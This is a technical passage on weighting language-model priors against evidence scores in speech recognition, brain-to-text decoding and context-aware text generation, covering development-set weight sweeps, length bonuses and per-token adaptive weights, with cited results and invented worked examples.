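Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara (2026) combined scores in this way to re-rank candidate transcripts in *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition*. They looked up most of the language model's probabilities in a table prepared in advance to save computation. Their method lowered the error rate in 28 of 39 combinations of recogniser and test set, counting the best of four versions in each case. With the recogniser Whisper-small, it lowered the error rate on all nine test sets, by 8 percentage points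 on average. It made almost no difference with the stronger Whisper-large-v3, and often made the recogniser CRDNN/RNNLM worse. These tests measured the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of standardising.

The set of scores used to compute the mean and standard deviation also matters. Li and colleagues used one mean and one standard deviation for a whole collection of recordings, which is equivalent to changing the weight once and so loses no information. Standardising within each candidate list does lose information, as these invented log-likelihoods show.

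| Candidate | Clear recording | Noisy recording | Either one, standardised within its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| bees | −20 | −90.0 | 1.22 |
| keys | −24 | −90.2 | 0.00 |
| peas | −28 | −90.4 | −1.22 |

The clear recording fits "bees" about 55 times as well as "keys", because the scores differ by 4. The noisy one fits "bees" only 1.2 times as well, so the prior should determine the choice. After standardising, the two lists of scores are identical, so the noisy recording counts as much as the clear one. Standardising also removes the low level of the noisy scores. Subtracting the same number from every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking, but a system that should decline to answer when every candidate fits badly can no longer detect that case.

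For mixing, the differences between examples help to show how much the evidence is worth. Standardising within each example removes them, which can be useful in other work, as when Chan and colleagues wanted easy and hard problems to be comparable while studying whether better approximations gave better answers.

### When the vocabularies differ

Two models may also divide text differently. A recogniser might split "beekeeper" into "bee", "keep" and "er", and a language model might split it into "beek" and "eeper". These tokens don't match, so the system cannot add the two models' scores token by token. Retraining one model with the other's vocabulary takes a lot of compute, and transcripts may contain too few examples of a large language model's rarer tokens for a recogniser to learn them.

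*Delayed Fusion* (Hori, Kocour et al., 2025) adds the language model's score only after a word is complete. The recogniser first extends each candidate, and the search discards the weaker ones, so the language model has fewer to score. A word is complete when the next token starts a new one. The system then splits the completed word into the language model's tokens, computes their log-probability and adds it to the candidate's total. It can also score several words in one call.

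Waiting longer reduces computation but raises the risk that the search discards the right candidate before the language model scores it. The team measured this trade-off on difficult audiobook recordings, using a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| When the language model scores the candidates | Word error rate | Seconds of computing per second of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.41% | 0.018 |
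| After recognition, on the ten best candidates | 6.03% | 0.029 |
| Every 3.84 seconds of audio | 5.78% | 0.041 |
| Every 0.96 seconds of audio | 5.73% | 0.063 |
| Whenever the shortest candidate has grown | 5.68% | 0.115 |

Even the longest delay during recognition gave fewer errors than waiting until the end. The researchers also trained a second recogniser with the language model's vocabulary to use ordinary shallow fusion. It had an error rate of 5.75% and took more than twice as long as the setup in the last row of the table. With a different search method, shallow fusion had a lower error rate than delayed fusion, at 5.19% against 5.35%. Delayed fusion is therefore mainly a way to avoid retraining, and it does not always give the lowest error rate.

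Chan and colleagues instead use bytes, the units in which computers store characters, as a smaller common unit. They convert each model's token probabilities into byte probabilities by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text. This puts any two language models on the same scale, but the system must compute an approximation at every byte.

### Tokens, words or whole sentences

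Systems with a shared vocabulary still have to choose how much text to score at a time. A system that samples one token at a time must rescale the combined scores at each step so they add up to 1. This rescaling is why "a great guy." beat "Carl Sagan." in the GPT-2 experiment.

Suppose a language model and an image model each assign probabilities to two-word descriptions. For the first word, both give "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.4. After "red", the language model gives "bus" 0.9 and "kite" 0.1, while the image model gives "bus" 0.1 and "kite" 0.9. After "green", both give "hat" a probability of 1.

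| Phrase | Language model | Image model | Product of whole phrases | Product rescaled at each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red bus | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.14 | **0.35** |
| red kite | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.14 | **0.35** |
| green hat | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.71** | 0.31 |

The models agree on "green hat". Multiplying the probabilities of whole phrases makes it clearly the most likely of the three, but multiplying word by word makes it the least likely. After "red", the products for "bus" and "kite" are 0.09 each, or 0.18 together. The total is low because the models disagree about how to continue, but rescaling raises it to 1, which makes "red bus" and "red kite" 5.6 times as likely. After "green", the total is already 1, so rescaling doesn't change the probability of "green hat".

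Beam search can avoid this problem by adding up the scores without rescaling them. It ranks finished phrases correctly as long as "green" is kept after the first step, but a beam of one would keep only "red". For sampling, Chan and colleagues generate several partial texts in parallel and use the total from each step as a weight. They then copy partial texts with high weights and drop those with low ones. A text that begins with "red" gets a weight of 0.18 at the second word, against 1 for "green", so most copies end up with "green hat". In their experiments, accuracy was mostly higher when the samples matched the whole-text product more closely.

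The evidence score sometimes determines how much text to score at once. The similarity between a picture and the word "a" means very little, so an image score may only be useful for a phrase or a finished caption. Scoring finished text also avoids the rescaling problem, but it can only select the right caption if that caption is among the candidates.

### The plausibility cutoff

Even well-prepared scores can favour an absurd token. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a small language model's log-probability from a large one's to favour what only the large model has learned. In one of its examples, "1961" was a correct continuation, but the token "NetMessage" got the highest score, 10.6. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the small model's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower. The score can also undervalue an obvious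 continuation. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is close to zero and worse continuations score higher.

Their remedy, the plausibility cutoff, removes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. This rules out "NetMessage". After "unic", it leaves only "orn", which is then chosen regardless of its score. Step 2 of likelihood-constrained acoustic reranking applies the same rule with a fraction of 0.55 instead of 0.1.

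When the same model runs both with and without the evidence, the cutoff should use the probabilities it gives with the evidence. In the farmer's sentence, the log-priors of "keys" and "bees" differ by 3. If that whole gap comes from the one word, "bees" has only 5% of the prior probability of "keys". A cutoff at a tenth of the top word's prior probability would remove "bees", the right word, before the evidence was considered.

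The cutoff by itself also affects sampling, because it removes the long tail of improbable tokens. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that this removal explains gains in image description that others had credited to the contrast between two predictions.

The cutoff protects against semantic drift but causes some evidence neglect. Suppose a speaker mentions a rare surname, and the recogniser gives it a probability of 0.05 and the top token, a common word, 0.60. The surname has about 8% of the top token's probability, so a 10% cutoff removes it, however well it fits the sound.

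## Setting one weight on held-out data

Theory gives a starting value for the weight, but the best value depends on how wrong each score is, which developers can only learn from examples with known answers. They usually try a range of weights on a development set, a collection of examples held out from training, and keep the one that works best.

### The procedure

1. Fix the candidate generator, meaning the models, the beam width and any other setting that affects which texts the system considers. If possible, save the candidate lists so that every weight ranks the same texts.
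2. Choose the measure to optimise, such as the word error rate or the number of unsupported words.
3. Compute this measure on the development set for a range of weights, including zero.
4. Plot the measure against the weight and look at the shape of the curve as well as its lowest point.
5. Freeze the chosen weight and all other settings.
6. Run the system once on a test set that played no part in the choice.

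The first step matters because a poor search can harm the output as much as a poor weight. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports a word error rate of 36.6% for sentences decoded from brain recordings when the beam search kept 50 partial sentences, and 67.7% when it kept only one at the same weight.

The candidate list also limits what any weight can achieve. The oracle error rate is the error rate a system would have if it always picked the best candidate on its list. When Li and colleagues re-ranked transcripts of noisy audiobooks, the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 76.9% and an oracle error rate of 75.6%, so no weight could have lowered its error rate by more than 1.3 percentage points. On the same recordings, Whisper-small had an error rate of 39.0% and an oracle error rate of 23.1%, so re-ranking could have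 lowered its error rate by up to 15.9 points.

The choice of measure can change which system looks best. Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, added language models to a Hausa speech recogniser and tested it on medical sentences. The word error rate was slightly lower with a language model trained on health news (23.6%) than with a general one (24.0%). But the recogniser missed slightly more medical terms with the health model (24.2%) than with the general one (23.8%). These gaps may be due to chance. The recogniser did much worse without a language model, with a word error rate of 29.6% and 31.3% of the terms missed.

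When data are scarce, developers can rotate the development and test sets. The Hausa team had only 25 sentences, each read by ten speakers. They divided the sentences into five groups, tuned the weights on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test set. The same ten speakers read every group, so the results apply only to new sentences from those speakers.

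### A worked sweep

Suppose a developer is tuning λ, the weight on the language model, for a system that transcribes farmers' spoken notes. The development set contains 1,000 words, and a listener has sorted the system's errors into two kinds. An unsupported word reads naturally but isn't what the farmer said, like "keys" for "bees". A visible error is a garbled word that any reader would notice. All the numbers are invented.

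| λ | Visible errors | Unsupported words | Total errors | Cost if an unsupported word counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 22 | 142 | 186 |
| 0.2 | 78 | **18** | 96 | 132 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 24 | 74 | **122** |
| 0.6 | 30 | 36 | **66** | 138 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 60 | 84 | 204 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 95 | 117 | 307 |

A sweep for the lowest word error rate would pick 0.6, where more than half of the remaining errors are unsupported words. At 0.2 there are only half as many unsupported words, but the total rises from 66 to 96. (The number of unsupported words falls at first because a little help from the language model corrects some real words that merely sound right.)

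To choose between these weights, the developer can decide how many visible errors are as bad as one unsupported word. If this number is c, the penalty at each weight is the number of visible errors plus c times the number of unsupported words. With c = 3, the penalty is lowest at a weight of 0.4. The developer doesn't need an exact value for c, because 0.4 remains the best weight in the table for any c between about 1.7 and 4.7. Below that range 0.6 is better, unless c is close to zero, and above it 0.2 is better. If someone will check every transcript against the recording, the two kinds of error may be about equally serious. If the notes go straight into a veterinary record, one unsupported word could easily be as bad as ten visible errors.

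Sometimes it is easier to limit one kind of error than to decide how much it matters relative to another. When Choudhury and colleagues tuned Amazon's voice assistant for new topics, they tried to reduce errors on those topics as much as possible while raising the error rate on ordinary requests by less than 0.5%. At one setting of their method, a weight of 0.5 cut errors on requests to pay for petrol by 32%, compared with 24% at a weight of 0.25. But it also raised the error rate on ordinary requests by 1.5% instead of 0.3%, so they kept the weight at 0.25. On another topic, errors fell by 2% at the lower weight and rose by 0.5% at the higher one.

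### A sweep with two weights

Many systems have more than one weight to set. Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, studied a system for a person with ALS, a disease that can take away the ability to speak. The system records from 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. A neural network turns the activity during attempted speech into probabilities for phonemes (speech sounds), and a decoder uses these to produce up to 100 candidate sentences. It ranks them by

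first-stage score = w × acoustic score + n-gram score

The acoustic score comes from the phoneme probabilities, and the n-gram score from a small language model based on three-word sequences. The published system sets the evidence weight w to 0.3, which corresponds to an evidence exponent of 0.3, or a λ of about 3.3.

A larger model then scores the same candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest

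final score = (1 − α) × z(first-stage score) + α × z(larger model's score)

Here z standardises each score within the candidate list, which puts the two scores on a common scale but removes information about how clear the brain signal was. Cinà compared three larger models. Two of these, OPT-6.7b and Qwen2.5-7B, are language models with about 7 billion parameters. For both, each candidate's score was its average log-probability per token. The third, Jev, is a commercial model that receives the whole list at once and returns a probability for each candidate.

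Every model scored the same saved lists, which contained the correct sentence 89% of the time and had an oracle error rate of 2.5%. Cinà first fixed w at 0.3 and tried 21 values of α on 419 development sentences, then searched over α and 17 values of w together. Cinà then ran each chosen setting once on 978 test sentences.

| Larger model | Best α with w = 0.3 | Word error rate | Best w and α together | Word error rate |
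|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.09% | 0.3, – | 8.09% |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.30 | 7.80% | 0.40, 0.45 | 7.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 7.75% | 0.45, 0.45 | 7.42% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 7.46% | 2.0, 0.75 | 6.93% |

The published w of 0.3 was best for the decoder alone but too low once a second language model was added. Adding OPT-6.7b with w still at 0.3 lowered the error rate by 0.29 points, and re-tuning w lowered it by another 0.60. The n-gram model and the larger model both score how much a sentence reads like English, so the acoustic score needs more weight to balance them. Cinà suggests that Jev largely takes over the n-gram model's role, which would explain why its best w is so much higher.

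The study had one participant, and differences of less than about half a point are hard to distinguish from chance. At w = 0.3, Jev was the only one of the three models that was clearly better than using no larger model, but after re-tuning all three were. Their ranking is uncertain.

As a control, Cinà gave the same task, choosing one sentence from a list, to OPT-6.7b, Qwen2.5-7B and Laya (a small open model of the same type as Jev). When they picked something other than the decoder's first choice, they were right at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for Jev. The best α in the sweep was zero for OPT-6.7b and Laya, which correctly indicated that their scores added nothing. When Cinà also re-tuned w for the three controls, their test error rates were between 8.09% and 8.37%, no better than the decoder alone and sometimes worse. The search over 357 pairs of weights had probably found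 some that fit the 419 development sentences by chance.

### How the best weight changes with the evidence

The better the evidence score, the less weight the language model should need. Jayalath and Parker Jones measured this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. A volunteer listened to about 80 hours of speech. The researchers then built short requests a patient might make from separate recordings of single words, and their system chose each word from a vocabulary of 92. They ranked sentences by the sum of their neural scores plus λ times their log-probability under the language model Qwen3-8B.

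They had up to five recordings of the brain's response to each word, and could average the predictions made from them to reduce noise. They chose λ on 50 development sentences, separately for each number of recordings.

| Recordings per word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen λ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent evidence exponent | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The language model's weight fell to a third of its starting value by the third recording and then stayed there. A set of 50 sentences is too small to rule out a further gradual fall. Over the same range, the word error rate on the 100 main test sentences fell from 65.6% with one recording to 36.6% with five. The researchers also measured how this error rate varied with λ using five recordings.

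| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 74.3% | 40.8% | **36.6%** | 47.7% | 59.7% | 73.8% |

Neither source was much use alone, but together they halved the error rate. This benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the brain responses between words. The curve also shows that an outdated weight raises the error rate. If they had kept the λ of 1.5 that suited one recording, the error rate with five recordings would probably have been between 48% and 60%.

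λ isn't the only setting that determines how much the brain signal counts. With several recordings, the system also multiplies the neural score by 1 + 2r, where r is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their predictions agree. Without this factor, the error rate at λ = 0.5 was 49.3%. Part of the difference may come simply from giving the neural score more weight, since the researchers changed this setting while leaving λ fixed.

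Speech recognition shows the same trend. McDermott and colleagues trained their YouTube recogniser further on increasing amounts of voice-search audio and re-tuned λ for shallow fusion each time. The best λ was 0.3 with no extra training, 0.2 with 10 to 1,000 hours, and 0.1 with 21,000 hours, while the recogniser's own error rate fell from 17.5% to 7.8%. This comparison is less clean than the MEG one because the recogniser also learned how people phrase voice searches from the extra audio, which left less for the language model to add.

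A better language model should get more weight. This fits the neuroprosthesis results, where the best α at the published w was 0.90 for Jev but only 0.30 and 0.45 for the other two models. Even a new prompt can change the prior enough to affect the error rate. Jayalath and Parker Jones told their language model that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. When they used a generic prompt instead and kept the same λ, the error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. A new λ might have reversed some of that increase.

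### Length bonuses

Each extra word usually lowers a sentence's total log-probability, so the language model tends to give shorter sentences higher scores, and a larger λ makes dropped words more likely. Suppose a recogniser scores "in the old barn" 1.2 points higher than "in the barn", while the language model gives the shorter phrase a log-probability 3 points higher. At λ = 0.3, the language model adds a 0.9-point advantage for the shorter phrase, which is too little to change the result, but at λ = 0.5 it adds 1.5 points and the system outputs "in the barn".

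The usual remedy is a length bonus b for every word or token:

log p(text|sound) + λ × log p(text) + b × length

In the example, b = 0.6 would restore "old" at λ = 0.5. But too large a bonus makes the system insert words that the speaker didn't say.

Developers need to tune the bonus together with λ, because both affect the balance between missing and inserted words. The table shows this for shallow fusion, using part of the development-set grid from McDermott and colleagues. Values are word error rates in per cent, with the lowest in each column in bold.

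| Length bonus b | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | **15.84** | **14.83** | 14.97 | 15.07 | 16.81 |
| 0.50 | 16.53 | 14.88 | 14.84 | 15.05 | 16.56 |
| 0.60 | 17.21 | 15.14 | **14.83** | 14.92 | 16.25 |
| 0.70 | 17.84 | 15.38 | 14.96 | **14.87** | **15.96** |

The best bonus b rises with λ. Increasing b from 0.40 to 0.70 raises the error rate by 2 points at λ = 0.15 but lowers it by nearly 1 point at λ = 0.45. Even with both settings tuned, shallow fusion increased the share of missing words on the test set from 3.9% to 4.6%, although the total error rate fell by 3 points.

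Machine translation has the same problem. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that a per-word bonus worked slightly better than dividing the total score by the length. The best bonus depended on the task and the beam width, so a developer who widens the beam should tune the bonus again. According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), dividing by length was still the most widely used method because it needs no tuning. That paper also describes a bonus that stops once the translation reaches an expected length.

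Brain decoders often have some information about length. The MEG system received the number of words in each sentence, so it needed no bonus. *EEGHyena2* (2026), which decodes text from readers' electrical brain activity, has a signal only for the words their eyes rest on. In its training data, readers skipped about one word for every three they looked at. The decoder can add up to two common words in each gap, with a bonus for each, but it also limits the total length. *EEGHyena2* fixed the language model's weight without tuning it, so the weight may be far from the best value.

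### Using the weight on other speech

A tuned weight may not suit recordings that differ from the development set. *Whisper-LM* (de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues, 2025) added language models to improve the Whisper speech recogniser in Basque, Galician and Catalan, with Spanish for comparison. Whisper is relatively weak in languages with little training data. The researchers first trained it further on Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, then added either an n-gram model, based on sequences of up to five words, or a large language model. For each language, an automated search tried 100 combinations of λ and the length bonus, using the smallest version of Whisper. The researchers reused the results for the larger versions to save computing time.

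The table shows word error rates in per cent. Only the Common Voice recordings resemble those used for tuning.

| Recordings | Smallest Whisper | With n-gram model | Whisper Large-v3 | With n-gram model | With large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, Common Voice | 30.3 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| Basque, AhoMyTTS | 35.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Galician, FLEURS | 27.4 | 23.6 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
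| Spanish, Common Voice | 16.6 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Spanish, audiobooks | 19.3 | 18.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The n-gram model helped most on Common Voice. Elsewhere its gains were usually smaller, and with the larger recognisers it sometimes increased errors. The worst case was the medium-sized Spanish Whisper model without the extra training, where the n-gram model cut the error rate on Common Voice from 6.4% to 5.0% but raised it on audiobooks from 4.6% to 7.5%. Audiobook text was the main source for the Spanish n-gram model, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A weight tuned on a weak recogniser may be too high for a strong one. The Basque results don't fit this explanation, though, because the larger recogniser gained proportionally more there.

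The tuning data could also have distorted the weights. The search used recordings that Whisper had already trained on, so Whisper probably looked more accurate than it would be on new speech, which would make the best λ too low. The n-gram models' training text may have made λ too high. It contained nearly 80% of the Basque Common Voice test sentences, and probably many of the tuning sentences too, which would make the language model look better than it is.

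The large language models gave smaller gains on Common Voice but did no harm on any of the other recordings. However, the researchers scored text by the probability of the model's most likely next token, a rough sign of its confidence in the text so far, rather than by the probability of the transcript. The results therefore don't show whether a large language model would be equally safe in ordinary shallow fusion.

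Speech researchers noticed this problem earlier. According to *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (2021), the best weights "fluctuate dramatically on different test sets", and the best weight for one set can make the recogniser worse on another. The paper's remedy is to train the recogniser with the language model already attached at a fixed weight, so that the recogniser adapts to that weight. Careful tuning then matters less, but developers must retrain the recogniser, and avoiding this is one of the main advantages of shallow fusion.

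### Signs of a badly set weight

If the lowest error rate is at the edge of the grid, the true optimum may be outside it. In the Hausa study, the best length bonus was the highest value on the grid, 1.5, in four of the five tuning rounds. Ankeli and colleagues also tried subtracting a general language model's score to correct for the recogniser's internal prior. The best weight for that correction was 0.1 in every round, the lowest value on a grid that did not include zero. Its test error rate of 23.3% was not significantly better than the 23.6% of plain shallow fusion, so the correction may have added nothing. If the optimum is exactly zero, as with OPT-6.7b and Laya in the neuroprosthesis controls, the developer can drop that score.

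When the error rate rises steeply on either side of the best weight, a small change in conditions could add many errors. With five MEG recordings, doubling the best λ added 11 points to the error rate, while halving it added 4. When the curve is this lopsided, a weight slightly to the gentler side of the minimum is safer than the minimum itself. The exact weight matters less when the curve is flat. In McDermott and colleagues' grid, the corrected fusion score stayed within half a point of its best result for weights from 0.4 to 0.7, with the length bonus held fixed.

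The third sign is a best value that changes from one sample of the data to the next. In the Hausa study, λ was 0.8 in all five rounds, but the length bonus was 0.0 in one round and 1.5 in the others. Any two rounds shared 15 of their 20 tuning sentences, so the agreement on λ is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, but the jump in the bonus is a clear warning. Developers can run a similar check by drawing random samples from the development set and repeating the sweep on each. Recordings of the same sentence should stay together, because ten readings of one sentence provide less information than ten different sentences.

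If the best weight varies at random, a larger development set should make the estimate more stable. More data won't help if quiet recordings consistently need one weight and noisy recordings another, because no single weight suits both.

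## Letting the weight change at each token

A fixed weight is the same for every word, but the two models' errors vary from word to word. Suppose the farmer says "Ailsa kept the bees in the old barn" beside the idling tractor, and the system still has to decide two of the words. The odds in the table are invented.

| Word spoken | Rival | Odds from the language model | Odds from the recording | Exponents that give the right word |
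|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | and | 20 to 1 for "in" | 4 to 1 for "and" | below 2.2 |
| Ailsa | Alice | 200 to 1 for "Alice" | 8 to 1 for "Ailsa" | above 2.5 |

The system raises the recording's odds to the power τ and compares the result with the language model's odds. It keeps "in" only if 4^τ is below 20, which requires τ below about 2.16. It writes "Ailsa" only if 8^τ is above 200, which requires τ above about 2.55, so no single value of τ produces both words.

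An exponent of 1 would suit every word if both models were well calibrated, but a language model's odds are more accurate for some words than for others. The word "in" appears in millions of its training sentences, so its odds for that word are probably about right. It has no information that the farmer has a neighbour called Ailsa, so its odds of 200 to 1 are much too strong. Errors on names also tend to do more harm than errors on function words like "in", because names carry more of a sentence's facts.

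Several methods therefore compute a new weight for each token, using some feature of the models' probabilities to estimate how far to trust the evidence.

### The language model's uncertainty

Chen and colleagues used such a formula, uncertainty-aware dynamic fusion, in their system for correcting speech transcripts. It measures the language model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) × ln p(y)

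The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Each candidate's score is then

p_LM(y) + (sigmoid(H) − 0.5) × p_evidence(y)

where sigmoid(H) = 1/(1 + e^(−H)). The language model always has a weight of 1, while the recogniser's weight starts at 0 and approaches 0.5 as the entropy grows. The formula assumes that the language model is right when it is sure. In one test sentence, the model wrongly ranked "how" first, but its entropy was 9.91. The recogniser therefore got a weight of almost 0.5, enough for its own choice, "all", to win.

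The table compares word error rates, in per cent, with those for fixed weights tuned on held-out data.

| Speech | Language model alone | Tuned fixed weights | Changing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about air travel | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| Recordings with background noise | 6.75 | 6.17 | 6.08 |

Part of the gain comes from calibration, which only the changing weight had in this comparison. Against calibrated fixed weights, the changing weight made only about one fewer error per 1,100 words on the air-travel questions. Without calibration, it did slightly worse than the fixed ones. The gain also depended on the recogniser. With a weaker recogniser that got 12.2% of words wrong by itself, the error rate was 1.52% with the changing weight and 1.51% with the fixed weights. The formula doesn't measure the recogniser's quality, so it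 gives a bad recogniser as much weight as a good one.

The method can fail badly when the language model is confident but wrong, because it then gives the evidence little weight. Suppose the language model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.05. Its entropy is 0.20, which makes the evidence weight about 0.05. Even if the recogniser gives the right token a probability of 0.99, that token scores only 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.10, against 0.95 for the wrong one. A log-linear combination with both weights at 1 would have picked the right token, because the recogniser's odds of 99 to 1 for it are greater than the language model's 19 to 1 against it.

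Close decisions are also hard to overturn. When the language model's probability is split between two tokens, its entropy is at most ln 2, which limits the evidence weight to 0.17. Even a completely certain recogniser can then change the outcome only if the language model's top token has a probability below about 0.58. After calibration, 94% of the language model's tokens still had a top probability above 0.9, and the formula can't overturn any of those. This is less damaging here than with a text-only prior, because the language model's input included candidate transcripts from a stronger recogniser, so its confidence partly reflected the sound.

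### The recogniser's uncertainty

A system can also start from the recogniser and rely more on the language model when the sound is unclear. Zhou and Li (2025), in *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models*, did this to help Whisper with names and other keywords. Their language model reads a list of likely keywords, such as the contacts on a phone. The score for each token is

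recogniser's logit + sigmoid(H_rec) × language model's logit

where H_rec is the recogniser's entropy. This is a log-linear combination in which λ is 0.5 when the recogniser is certain and approaches 1 as its uncertainty grows. It assumes that a recogniser is unsure when it has misheard.

Suppose the speaker says "Ailsa", but the recogniser gives "Alice" a probability of 0.95 and "Ailsa" 0.05. Then λ is 0.55, and the language model corrects the mistake only if it gives "Ailsa" more than about 210 times the probability of "Alice". If λ were 1, anything over 19 times would be enough. In practice λ varies less than the formula suggests, because it reaches only 0.67 when the recogniser splits its probability equally between two words.

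The full system also has a second module that can copy a whole keyword from the list. The table shows results, in per cent, for two Chinese test sets with the language model Qwen2-1.5B.

| System | Read speech: character errors | Read speech: keywords recognised | Car commands: character errors | Car commands: keywords recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 5.2 | 80.6 | 11.5 | 40.8 |
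| With token mixing | 4.3 | 86.9 | 10.2 | 61.8 |
| With keyword copying | 4.5 | 95.5 | 8.6 | 73.1 |
| With both | 3.7 | 96.4 | 7.7 | 79.8 |

Mixing helped on both sets, but copying recovered more of the keywords. On English talks with slides, the full system lowered the word error rate from 9.28% to 9.14% and raised the share of keywords recognised from 92.2% to 95.2%. These comparisons remove whole modules and never hold λ constant, so they don't show how much the uncertainty signal adds. Zhou and Li also trained part of the recogniser with the formula in place, and that part might have adapted to a fixed λ just as well.

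### How much the passage changes the prediction

When one model runs with and without a passage, a method can measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, use this distance as the strength α in context-aware decoding (CAD). Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ × KL(p_with‖m) + ½ × KL(p_prior‖m)

Here m is the average of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. The evidence exponent is 1 + JSD, so it lies between 1 and 2. The method assumes that a large JSD means the passage conflicts with the model's memory, and that the passage should take precedence.

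A small distance between the distributions with and without the passage keeps AdaCAD's adjustment small, which protects answers on which they agree. In an earlier example, the first of two tokens had a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.6 with it. CAD at α = 1 lowered its probability to 0.2, so the second token was chosen instead. The JSD between the distributions with and without the passage is only 0.09. AdaCAD therefore uses α = 0.09, which gives an exponent of 1.09, and the first token stays ahead with a probability of 0.56.

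Wang and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions. In one set, NQ-SWAP, researchers had replaced the answer in each passage with a different name, and the replacement counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama3-8B answered correctly.

| Method | Average on the other five sets | NQ-SWAP |
|---|---|---|
| Passage without amplification (α = 0) | **62.9** | 47.8 |
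| CAD, α = 1 | 43.3 | **77.9** |
| CAD, α tuned for each set | 59.2 | – |
| AdaCAD | 62.6 | 62.3 |

The paper reports that AdaCAD gains 3.4 points over CAD with a tuned α. However, the tuned values were all 0.25 or 0.5, and α = 0 did better on average than either method, so including zero in the sweep would probably have removed the gain. On NQ-SWAP, where the answer in the passage always counts as correct, a large fixed α did much better than AdaCAD.

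AdaCAD is more useful when a system receives both kinds of question and can't tell them apart. The AdaCAD paper tested this by combining NQ-SWAP with questions whose passages had been edited to agree with the model's own answers. Llama3-70B got 74.6% right with AdaCAD, 71.8% with α = 1 and 69.9% with α = 0. The comparison didn't include fixed values of α between 0 and 1, one of which might have done as well. The JSD separated the two groups only moderately. Its highest value within an answer averaged 0.45 where passage and memory conflicted and 0.28 where they agreed.

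In the same study, setting α from confidence alone worked less well than AdaCAD. ConfCD, an earlier method that uses the top token's probability to set α, averaged 66.2% over the six sets with Llama3-70B, compared with 68.7% for AdaCAD and 66.5% for α = 0.

For long texts, Wang and colleagues never let α fall below 0.3, because summaries tend to open with generic phrases that a model would write with or without the document, and the JSD therefore starts low. With this floor, AdaCAD scored 85.1 on an automatic measure of how faithful Llama3-70B's meeting and interview summaries were to their sources. CAD with α = 0.5 scored 83.9, and setting α to 0 gave 76.7.

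### Several signals in one formula

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals:

- D, the Rényi divergence, is another measure of the distance between the two distributions, chosen for its sensitivity to improbable tokens.
- ΔH is the amount by which the passage lowers the model's entropy. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) had already used a drop in uncertainty to set the weight of passages that may be irrelevant.
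- m is the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens when the model has the passage.

With the recommended settings, the published formula simplifies to

τ = sigmoid(5 × ln m − D − ΔH)

The paper says that more conflict should push τ towards 1, but in the formula a larger D lowers τ. The values of τ are also very small unless the model is nearly certain. Even with m = 0.9 and the other two signals at zero, τ is only 0.37.

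CoDe, the method in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, aims at dialogue that uses a passage without copying it, so it deliberately keeps part of the prior. Its exponent is

τ = δ × C_with / (C_prior + δ × C_with)

Here C is a model's confidence, the square root of its top token's probability divided by its entropy, and δ is 3 × e^JSD. If the two distributions are the same, τ is 0.75. τ rises when they differ more or when the passage makes the model more confident. This rests on the assumptions that confident predictions deserve more weight and that the passage should take precedence in a conflict.

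The next table applies each formula to two earlier examples, in which the passage lowers the probability of the prior's top token. Each pair of numbers gives the exponent and the resulting probability of that token.

| Method | Passage reverses the choice (0.8 → 0.3) | Passage weakens the choice (0.9 → 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD, α = 1 | 2.00, 0.04 | 2.00, 0.20 |
| AdaCAD | 1.19, 0.22 | 1.09, 0.56 |
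| CoDe | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.65, 0.74 |
| CoCoA, as published | 0.01, 0.80 | 0.00, 0.90 |

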